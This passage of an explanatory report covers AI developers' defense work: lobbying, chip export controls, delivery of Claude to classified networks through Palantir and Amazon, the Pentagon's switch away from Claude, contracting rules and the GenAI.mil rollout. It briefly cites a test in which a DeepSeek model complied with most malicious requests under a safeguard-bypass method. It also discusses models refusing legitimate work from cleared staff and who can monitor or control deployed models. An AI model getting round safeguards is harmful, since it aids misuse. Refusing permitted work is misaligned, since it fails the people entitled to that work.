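Disclosure forms list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so outsiders can't tell how much went to defense. Anthropic's subjects in spring 2026 included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

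Chip controls are the clearest test of what the spending achieved, because Nvidia lobbied against them. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times in 2025, and that Trump relaxed the ban on selling advanced chips to China in July and lifted it in December. A month later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), Amodei called the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. OpenAI did better with its request about state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to limit them.

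### Objections and replies

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, argues that the strategy of an "entente", Amodei's earlier name for his coalition of democracies, works against America's own security, whatever one thinks of China. He says nobody yet knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so the country that wins a race to build it may lose control of it, and talk of winning encourages everyone to build it faster.

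Answering the charge, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worries about racing, and that a close race is the worst kind because neither side can risk slowing down. He argued that chip controls widen America's lead by holding its rival back rather than by speeding America up, so they don't cut the time available for safety. With a two-year lead, America could use six months to make its models safe. He added that one law can bind all American companies, but no authority can bind both Washington and Beijing. Anthropic's May paper also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

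This is a good argument for chip controls if someone uses the lead to work on safety. None of the three requests in Anthropic's May paper would make an American company do so, and American companies are racing each other as well as China. Amodei's June proposal to let the government block dangerous models would partly address this. The argument is weaker as a defense of military sales, which give rival armies a reason to hurry regardless of their chip supply. Amodei said that his approach "may be futile" and involves real trade-offs.

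Critics also say the companies present commercial interests as national ones. The Decoder reports that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. The complaint is strongest against OpenAI's 2025 submissions, because a company with no interest in China would still have wanted free training data, cheap power and relief from state laws. Google and other companies asked for much the same things in their own responses to the White House, according to Just Security. The law Anthropic wants against distillation would likewise protect its main product.

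The companies can reply that a policy may serve both them and the country, and that nobody else can build the data centers. That argument is fair for electricity, where China has a large advantage in new capacity, but weaker for copyright. The companies' requests deserve more trust when they go against their own interests, such as Anthropic's call for controls that hurt one of its investors, or OpenAI's support for laws on how its military customers may use AI.

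Some critics think the companies exaggerate the threat from China. Amodei partly agrees about DeepSeek. He wrote in January 2025 that many claims about its threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", that its model matched American ones seven to ten months older, and that its staff seemed to be curious researchers rather than adversaries. Anthropic's May paper quotes an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If China is that far behind, the case for urgency seems weaker.

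Anthropic answers that the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips, and the chip gap will last only if governments defend it. Amodei expects China to catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but thinks the years up to 2030 will decide the balance of power. His case for urgency thus depends more on how soon AI becomes militarily decisive than on how strong China is today. Anthropic also says that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate drone swarms. That would justify concern about Chinese military AI, but it doesn't show that China is about to lead.

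A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". The critic thinks it reckless to give powerful AI to the US military under Trump, who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei wrote in the same essay that some democracies are losing the safeguards that keep their armies from turning on their own people, but he still concluded that democracies should have the technology, within limits.

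## Integrators and cloud providers as delivery channels

A developer that decides to work for the military must get its model onto classified networks that its own servers cannot reach, usually by handing over a copy. The copy consists of the model's weights, billions of numbers, and whoever has them and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer. On a Secret network, a cloud provider hosts the copy, the provider and the Pentagon test it, and an integrator such as Palantir connects it to military data. The developer may have little to do after that.

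### How Claude reached the Secret network

Anthropic began building partnerships and seeking approvals for government work in 2023, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened its lawsuit in California. It first offered two Claude 3 models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Agencies could get them in GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, or from an Amazon marketplace for the intelligence agencies.

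In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, software that lets a language model work with an organization's own records. Claude ran on Amazon SageMaker, a service for hosting machine learning models, in a Palantir environment authorized at Impact Level 6, which covers Secret data. Neowin's *Anthropic's Claude AI models now available for US defense agencies* notes that Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with this authorization.

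Contractors need security accreditations to provide software for high-security government work, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Companies that already have them are therefore natural channels for those that don't. Anthropic could rely on its partners' approvals instead of building a classified cloud, which probably explains much of its lead over rivals. From March 2025, the Pentagon also used Claude Gov through partner platforms.

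Anthropic gave each new Claude model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, according to the California court's order. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then tested the model with prompts that resembled real work and compared its behavior with that of other models and of people. Anthropic responded to questions and feedback but did not run or supervise the tests.

An installed model stays as it is. Ordinary software gets patches, but to change Claude, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which must pass the tests before anyone uses it in operations.

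| Step | Who controls it | What Anthropic can do or see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | It shapes the model's behavior, including what it tends to refuse |
| Hosting on an isolated network | Amazon and Palantir | It cannot reach, change or switch off the copy |
| Testing and approval | The cloud providers and the Pentagon | It responds to feedback |
| Building the model into an application | Palantir | It learns what Palantir tells it |
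| Daily use | The Pentagon | It sees no prompts |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The evidence came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in supplying it because the Pentagon had accused the company of being able to disable Claude mid-operation. The government had just as much interest in disproving Anthropic's claim but offered nothing to rebut it.

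The government dropped the same accusation in the appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation anyway. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The argument about training has some force, since training determines much of what a model will do and testers can try only a limited number of prompts. The argument about updates is weaker, because the Pentagon can test an update and decline to install it.

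The Pentagon can see its own prompts. Palantir is closer to them than Anthropic is because it runs the software officers type them into, but it is unclear how much Palantir's cleared staff can read.

### The routes of OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's models were available earlier through Microsoft, which sells access to them on its Azure cloud. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on an Azure network that has no internet connection and serves US intelligence agencies. Microsoft runs the service, so OpenAI's role is much like Anthropic's when Amazon and Palantir deliver its models.

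OpenAI wanted a larger role in its own February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. It says its models will run only in the cloud and not "at the edge", meaning on field devices such as drones or vehicle computers. It also says that it runs its own safety stack, the filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use, and that OpenAI employees with security clearances stay "in the loop".

These conditions depend on one another. A model in a data center can have filters running beside it and cleared staff on hand, whereas a model aboard a drone may have to work with no connection to anyone. "In the loop" is vague, though. It could mean that OpenAI's staff read prompts or only that they are available to give advice, and OpenAI would learn far more about how the military uses its models if its staff read prompts.

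When OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI had just announced a partnership to offer them there to businesses. It also planned to send engineers to work with the Pentagon on safety.

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's purely contractual ones because it stays involved after delivery. It says it kept "full discretion over our safety stack", which includes the ability to change the safeguards around the model while the military is using it. If OpenAI does stay involved in this way, the Pentagon has accepted the kind of continuing influence that it wrongly thought Anthropic had.

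Google both develops Gemini and provides the cloud that hosts it. Its isolated cloud was already authorized for Secret data, so Google did not need Amazon or Microsoft to host the model. It also cannot say that another company is the operator. If Google's cleared staff maintain the servers, Google may be able to learn more about military use than Anthropic could, even though Google's main offices have no connection to the network.

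xAI supplies the Pentagon through its owner, SpaceX. TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants* shows that the Pentagon's list of suppliers for its most sensitive systems includes SpaceX but not xAI. SpaceX already had experience with defense contracts from selling satellite services to the military under the name Starshield. Much less is public about how Grok is installed than about how Claude is, because no lawsuit has brought the details into court.

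### The Maven Smart System

Cloud hosting gives an officer only a model that can answer questions. Palantir adds intelligence reports, maps and imagery for the model to work with.

Palantir delivers large language models to defense users through the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Analysts use it to find and sort satellite images and drone footage, then pass the results to a large language model for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials also used Claude in Maven to help write the one-page briefs that go up the chain of command. Some allied countries share intelligence with the United States through the platform.

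Project Maven's original neural networks could mark a truck in a video frame. The language model can read those marks together with the location and last week's reports, and write a paragraph proposing what the truck is for. That paragraph is more useful to a commander than a box around a truck, but its errors are harder to spot.

A command that already uses Maven doesn't have to choose or install a language model. The model comes built into software the staff know, and Palantir can connect another one when the Pentagon approves it. This makes Palantir a powerful distributor. When Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in 2025, to identify possible uses and eventually design a prototype, officers on classified networks were already using Claude through Palantir.

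### Whose rules apply

Claude's delivery through Palantir also determined which parties had agreed to which terms. Companies whose platforms delivered Claude to the Pentagon agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy written for defense work. As of January 2026, this version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The permission for offensive cyber operations went well beyond what Anthropic's public help page on exceptions suggested.

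If an officer broke one of the bans, Anthropic would probably have to complain first to Palantir, the company that had accepted its terms. Palantir would then have to confront the Pentagon, its own customer, on behalf of a supplier it could replace. Palantir would also be more able than Anthropic to notice the breach, but would have less reason to report it.

One episode shows how a developer learns about the use of its model. Built In reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the dispute over Claude came to a head when this became known. Under Secretary Emil Michael later told the California court that an Anthropic executive had brought up Claude's use in an operation when speaking to a company that supplies operational software. The court did not name the executive, the company or the operation.

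Michael presented the remark as Anthropic questioning whether the use was proper. The evidence doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

Anthropic could not look up what Claude had done, so one of its executives had to ask a vendor. The Pentagon learned of the question and then cited it as one of its reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. Other developers that supply models through integrators may conclude that it is safer not to ask how their models were used.

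### Moving classified work off Claude

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Anthropic's services within six months, after the company refused to drop its two bans. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, so the department had to replace its main classified model while using it in a war.

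Loading another company's weights is fairly simple, but replacing what people have built around the old model is harder. Palantir's Maven software contained prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a March Reuters report carried by Military Times. Developers stood to lose agents they had created to search huge amounts of data. Some staff who had used Claude to query large datasets went back to doing it by hand in Excel.

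New systems also need new approvals. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

One Pentagon technologist said that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. A chief information officer at another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. An IT contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Most of these people spoke anonymously in the first weeks, and several clearly preferred Claude, so their accounts are more reliable on the inconvenience than on how long the change would take.

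The September deadline slipped by about a month. Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that all classified work would be off Claude by the end of the month. Mondaq (2026) gives 30 September as the date for ending all Anthropic-related activities. Michael called the transition "great" and, according to Vincent, said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He also said that the department's earlier reliance on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute.

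On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was built into Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months before. Palantir may have switched most of Maven while some older workflows still relied on Claude, or the sources' knowledge of Maven may have been out of date. No public evidence resolves the discrepancy. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon policy adviser, took the delay as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play".

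Even so, the Pentagon finished in a little over seven months, well under Saunders's figure of 12 to 18 months. It may have sped up its approvals, or accepted the risk of using new models with less testing than usual. Palantir stayed in place throughout, and the department could replace the model inside Maven much more easily than Maven itself.

The Pentagon's remaining legal power over contractors comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security. Once a Pentagon contracting officer applies the ban to a contract, the contractor must find out whether Claude is in anything it delivers and whether its staff or subcontractors use Claude to do the work. It may generally keep using Claude for unrelated business, but it must be able to show that this use is separate from the contract. For a company whose programmers use Claude every day, that could be harder than removing one model from a server.

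By late November the Pentagon was describing its use of Claude more narrowly. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the department used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses. In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government.

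Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A win there would lift the ban but would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks. Even the California judge who ruled for Anthropic wrote that the department is free to choose its own AI supplier.

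## Contracts, prices and the Pentagon-wide rollout

The Pentagon hired OpenAI in June 2025 under an other transaction agreement, a flexible contract that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules and lets both sides expand the work without a new competition. OpenAI's was one of four agreements with AI developers that year. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which is a poor guide to what any company has earned. Three of the four companies have since extended their agreements to classified networks.

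### How an other transaction agreement works

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets out how an agency asks for bids, picks a winner and checks a supplier's costs. Companies that don't normally sell to the government often find those rules too slow and costly to follow. In 1989 Congress let DARPA sign "other" transactions for research, and it later let the whole Defense Department use them for prototypes and production. The two sides negotiate their own terms from a "blank sheet of paper," according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

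The directors of DARPA and of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, may sign for a prototype. So may the secretaries of the military departments and anyone else whom the defense secretary designates. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a deal must also meet at least one of four conditions:

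- a "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the deal

A nontraditional contractor can be very large. GAO counts Microsoft as one, with $1.7 billion in these agreements over four years. OpenAI's entry in HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, lists significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding, so OpenAI probably qualified under the first condition. The legal definition of a prototype includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a chatbot the public had used for years could qualify.

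Under these agreements, the Pentagon doesn't have to publish a formal request for proposals or use the standard procedure for choosing a winner. The supplier doesn't have to follow the government's usual accounting rules. Only the government can end an ordinary contract at will, but officials told GAO that some of these agreements let the supplier withdraw too. Ethics rules still apply, and the Pentagon must hold a competition where practicable. GAO can usually inspect the records of agreements worth more than $5 million, but companies that have had no other auditable government deal in the previous year are exempt.

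For agreements between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the method is essential to the prototype's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must make that decision, and Congress's defense committees must get 30 days' notice. The four AI agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, but the Pentagon signed them separately, so each stayed below the $500 million threshold for notifying Congress.

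The Defense Department may give a prototype's participants a production contract without another competition if it chose them competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. It may do so even if the original call for proposals never mentioned production. The department decides whether the prototype succeeded. For a production deal above $100 million, one of a short list of officials must find the deal essential to critical national security objectives and tell Congress at the time.

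The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is on that list. He also supervises the Pentagon's AI office, so the same official can negotiate with a developer, oversee its prototype and approve it for production.

HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded, which would meet the first requirement for awarding follow-on work without another competition. A company that wasn't selected in 2025 could still get its own agreement, but it may never have a chance to bid against OpenAI for that follow-on work.

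Speed is the main argument for the method. One official told GAO that suppliers took three to six months to submit proposals for an ordinary contract and one or two months for these agreements. But the Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always faster, because the parties may have to negotiate every term.

The main argument against these agreements is cost. An official who had run such a production agreement thought the government would have got a better price under the ordinary rules, which would have forced the supplier to reveal more about its costs. Of 18 weapons programs that GAO examined, ten had switched or planned to switch to ordinary contracts for production. The Pentagon can judge prices more easily for chatbots than for missiles, because it can compare similar products from several companies.

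Pentagon commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in the 2016 fiscal year to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for the department's main software program, and in April Trump ordered the department to prefer them. But the department doesn't know how many prototypes lead to production. Its report to Congress for 2023 listed 48 ordinary production contracts that had grown out of prototypes, but GAO found that only seven qualified.

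### What the $200 million ceiling means

The Department of Defense's award notice, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000. On the day of the award, the department obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 of that, about 1%. It could commit the rest later if it wanted more work.

HigherGov's record, last updated nine months later on 31 March 2026, still shows about $2 million committed. An amendment had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. By 31 March, OpenAI had also agreed to put its models on classified networks.

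OpenAI may have earned more from the Pentagon than the $2 million in this record. Payments for classified work may be recorded elsewhere or not made public, and the database has visible flaws. For example, it lists the work in Las Vegas, while its own description puts most of it around Washington. But the record doesn't support a figure of $800 million in AI spending, which is the sum of the four contract ceilings.

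Smaller agreements can commit more money at the start. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for training on an AI platform. According to HigherGov, the agreement committed $3.5 million at the start, nearly twice the first commitment under the $200 million deal.

Contract ceilings are also a poor guide to spending on other technology. Microsoft's agreement to produce augmented reality headsets for the Army, a project its employees had protested in 2019, originally had a ceiling of $21.9 billion. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion to the program and was planning a new competition for the next version.

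Breaking Defense (2025) noted that OpenAI's deal was unusually short. It was due to end in about a year, while big Pentagon technology contracts often spread their headline value over many years, sometimes a decade. The short term suggested that the money would come quickly, but the extension to 2027 makes that less likely.

The contract ceiling still matters because it leaves room for the work to expand. OpenAI and Google both moved to classified networks by amending their existing agreements, so neither had to win a new competition first.

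### The four agreements of 2025

Google, Anthropic and xAI got their agreements in July 2025, a month after OpenAI. The Pentagon would not name the missions they would support, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). xAI's award came shortly after an update had led Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments, and weeks after Trump had threatened to cancel government contracts with Elon Musk's companies.

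The documents Biddle obtained are heavily redacted, but they show that the four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The agreements also cover a good deal besides software.

All four agreements contain a clause on two-way information sharing. The Pentagon could give the companies test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on their models' performance, upcoming uses and the direction of the technology. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. Some of the briefings would be classified.

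This exchange is useful because a developer can't build a good tool for logistics officers without knowing what they do. But it also lets a supplier see what its customer plans to buy and advise the customer on how much AI to use, an advantage that an ordinary contractor would want. Nothing in the released pages suggests that any company abused this position.

The companies also agreed to train military staff. Google was to lead several seminars on "responsible AI", and engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined crisis. Officials hoped that these sessions would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

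Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the documents cast doubt on the companies' promised limits, because the companies had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" for the military. The phrase is too broad to prove that, since it covers driverless supply trucks as well as drones that choose their own targets. Her wider point, that the companies work much more closely with the armed forces than the public knew, has better support.

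Later amendments added more products, which the government redacted, citing military secrecy and company confidentiality. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands and in war theaters. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which is entirely redacted. Biddle found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, where one would expect to find it. The released papers also include the request for fewer refusals, which OpenAI and the Pentagon call draft material.

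### Who checks the models

Under the agreements, the companies would also hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" for the Pentagon to predict how the next generation of models might cause problems. The reason given in the contracts is the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". This reasoning has some merit, because a developer sees a new model months before anyone else and the Pentagon wants to avoid surprises.

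Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who had criticized the company's 2024 rule change, objected that companies should not judge the risks of products they sell. She told Biddle that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored dramatic future dangers, such as an AI arms race, that also make the companies look important. She wants independent assessment instead. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. OpenAI's reply described its limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes automated decisions but did not address her objection.

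Both arguments can be right, because forecasting and approval are separate jobs. The Pentagon should ask developers what they expect from their next models, but it should not rely on their answers when it decides whether a model is fit for use. The released pages don't show that it relies on them for that decision.

The Pentagon's own testing of the models is harder to assess. In August 2025 its AI office would not explain how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official said the department would assess opportunities and risks as part of the prototyping, and that it used "risk management practices" throughout.

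That did not satisfy Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later merged with other offices into the CDAO. He supported experiments, but he thought the CDAO should have said plainly that it would work with the companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the government had received the models' weights, which would let it examine the models far more closely.

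Khlaaf argued that proper testing takes longer than the awards had allowed, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. She thought the four models would probably fall short of the usual standard for critical military systems. She also worried that small errors in routine paperwork could accumulate and affect intelligence reports and military decisions.

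Anthropic was the only company to answer DefenseScoop's questions. It said it did not share its model weights. It also cited its own "rigorous safety testing", an international certificate for how it manages AI, and public rankings in which Claude made things up less often than its rivals and resisted manipulation, but this evidence does not show how Claude performs on military work.

The cloud providers and the Pentagon did some testing of each new Claude model before operational use. This addresses part of the criticism, but only for one developer's models on classified networks. There is no comparable public account of testing for the chatbots that the Pentagon has offered to its whole staff.

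### From Gemini to three chatbots

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government, Google's version of Gemini for public agencies. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credits a small team, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, with building the platform. It also promises free training and claims that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers, but gives no measurement.

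Staff learned of the platform from an email in which Hegseth wrote, "I expect every member of the department to log in", according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. They were to make it part of their work immediately. Many had doubts. In interviews with DefenseScoop, one senior enlisted leader, put off by the forceful launch and unclear rules, had decided not to use it for the time being, and a reservist was surprised at how little guidance came from above. Others, including people who had used such tools, wanted the kind of training the military gives for nearly all its equipment. Still, within two months five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their standard AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

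According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The current War Department release also lists Oracle. All eight agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on networks classified Secret and above.

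The agreements on the list were less alike than they appear. OpenAI said its entry referred to the deal it had signed in February. NVIDIA's agreement covered its Nemotron models, which customers use to build agents, and not its chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports these details and adds that the Pentagon would not disclose what it was paying any of the companies. Michael told CNBC that he wanted a wider range of suppliers after the dispute with Anthropic.

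When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini. The dispute kept Claude out. On 31 August 2026, almost nine months after the opening, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the military, and Grok for Government, which SpaceX supplies under its Starshield name. All three tools now on the platform may handle sensitive unclassified data.

The two newcomers have similar uses. ChatGPT Mil is meant for work on documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and lets staff build custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks such as travel forms, according to Vincent. Grok for Government can answer quickly or more slowly and carefully, and has reusable "playbooks" that store an office's way of doing a job. Users can now put the same question to three models, although two models that give the same answer may both be wrong.

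### What a count of users shows

The Pentagon has mostly measured the rollout by the number of people who have used the platform. That figure passed one million within two months and reached 1.3 million in May 2026. In late June the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office put it at over 1.6 million. These are running totals, so they include anyone who logged in once and never returned.

In May the department reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person over about five months, or roughly two a week. Many people had joined late, so their weekly rate would have been higher, but the average is still far from Hegseth's wish for AI in everyone's work "every single day".

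The official totals also rule out the widely shared claim that GenAI.mil has 1.5 million daily users, which *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) made in June. At one prompt each per day, that many people would have produced the platform's first 57 million prompts in 38 days. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) attributed the same number to Michael without the word "daily", which fits the official totals much better.

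An average can also hide how unevenly people use a tool. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, studied a chatbot it had built for its own staff. In the first five weeks, 3,959 employees, about 35% of the workforce, tried it, and the median user entered only six prompts. The department has published no median for GenAI.mil.

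A better measure came in September, when a senior official said that more than two million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That would be about two-thirds of everyone with access. But the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok only a few weeks earlier, and many people may have logged in to see what was new. Several months of weekly figures would show whether use stayed that high.

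The user counts show that the platform can serve most of the department, which few government software projects achieve in their first year. They are weak evidence of demand, because the defense secretary has told everyone to log in, and they don't show whether the answers were correct or saved anyone time.

They may also argue that GenAI.mil improves security. Shanahan said in 2025 that Pentagon staff were already using commercial chatbots against the rules. If GenAI.mil draws those people away from private accounts, it protects sensitive information even if they use it very little.

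### Access for a dollar

The rest of the government got its chatbots through GSA. In April 2025 the agency began OneGov, a program in which it negotiates with technology companies on behalf of all federal agencies. That August ChatGPT and Claude became available to the whole executive branch for $1 per agency, and Gemini for 47 cents, according to *The coming AI reckoning* (Garland, 2026). Anthropic's offer also covered Congress and the courts.

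| Model | Introductory price | When that price ends | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Ended 30 September 2026 | Half price, charged by use, until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | Ended 31 October 2026, after an extension | 40% off, charged by use |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not announced |

The new deals charge by the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. OpenAI dropped its $15 monthly fee per user and requires no minimum purchase. Its offer extends to state, local and tribal governments and covers about 23 million people in all, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Google's deal includes some of its other AI tools and 20% off its cloud services, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.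 Anthropic got its new terms while the Pentagon was still excluding it.

Supporters think the government should use its size to negotiate. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare, asked whether people would "rather 50 different agencies negotiate" for similar services. Newbold was speaking of a cloud deal with Amazon, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. Cheap trials also let agencies test whether a tool is useful before they pay full price.

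GSA says the AI deals had saved about $1.4 billion by September 2026. That figure depends on what agencies would otherwise have spent, and few would have bought a chatbot for every employee at full price. GSA also says about 3.5 million federal employees have access, though they may not all use the tools. OpenAI reports just over a million government users, some of whom work for states and cities.

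Michael Garland, who specializes in government purchasing, fears that the low prices will cost agencies more in the long run. He compares them with a 2025 contract under which the Department of Veterans Affairs pays Microsoft $930 million a year. After decades with the same software, he argues, agencies renew their contracts without real competition. Cheap chatbots could create the same dependence faster, as staff get used to one company's product and build their work around it.

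Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, objected to the dollar deals because they generally covered the chat window but not the programming interface, through which an agency's own software can send requests to a model. An agency with that interface could build a system that works with any company's model and switch when a better or cheaper one appears, whereas staff who have only the chat window learn one company's product. Chaillan protested to GAO that the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". GAO dismissed the protests in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the argument.

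Edwards (2025) argued in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the deals put the government in an unbalanced power relationship, dependent on a few technology companies.

The first year only partly supports these critics. A GSA official conceded that prices will "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, and agencies that paid a dollar for ChatGPT in 2025 now pay for every token, though at half price and with no minimum. Google has kept its offer at 47 cents, and at least three companies are competing to serve the same staff. Garland's example took 30 years to develop, so one year of discounts is too short to show whether the critics are right.

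Budgeting is the more immediate problem. A one-dollar price is easy to plan for, but a bill based on use can jump when a few enthusiasts run AI agents. Analysts at the research firm Gartner complain that suppliers don't clearly explain how they count and charge for tokens, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

The Pentagon's stated answer to lock-in is an "architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Offering three models in one portal is a good start, and the department replaced Claude on its classified networks within months. But the features that make the new chatbots useful also make them harder to leave. An office that builds dozens of custom chatbots in ChatGPT Mil, or stores its procedures in Grok's playbooks, would have to rebuild them before switching. Users may also stay with the model they are given first. In GSA's study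 of its own chatbot, 82% of users never changed the default model, and Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months.

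## Government versions of the models

The three chatbots on GenAI.mil and the Claude models on classified networks are all government versions, but the companies adapted them to very different degrees. Anthropic changed Claude itself to refuse fewer requests from national security staff. For GenAI.mil, the Pentagon mostly announced secure hosting and office features. The difference matters when a model refuses a job even though the officer has clearance and the contract allows it.

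### Why ordinary models turn down legitimate work

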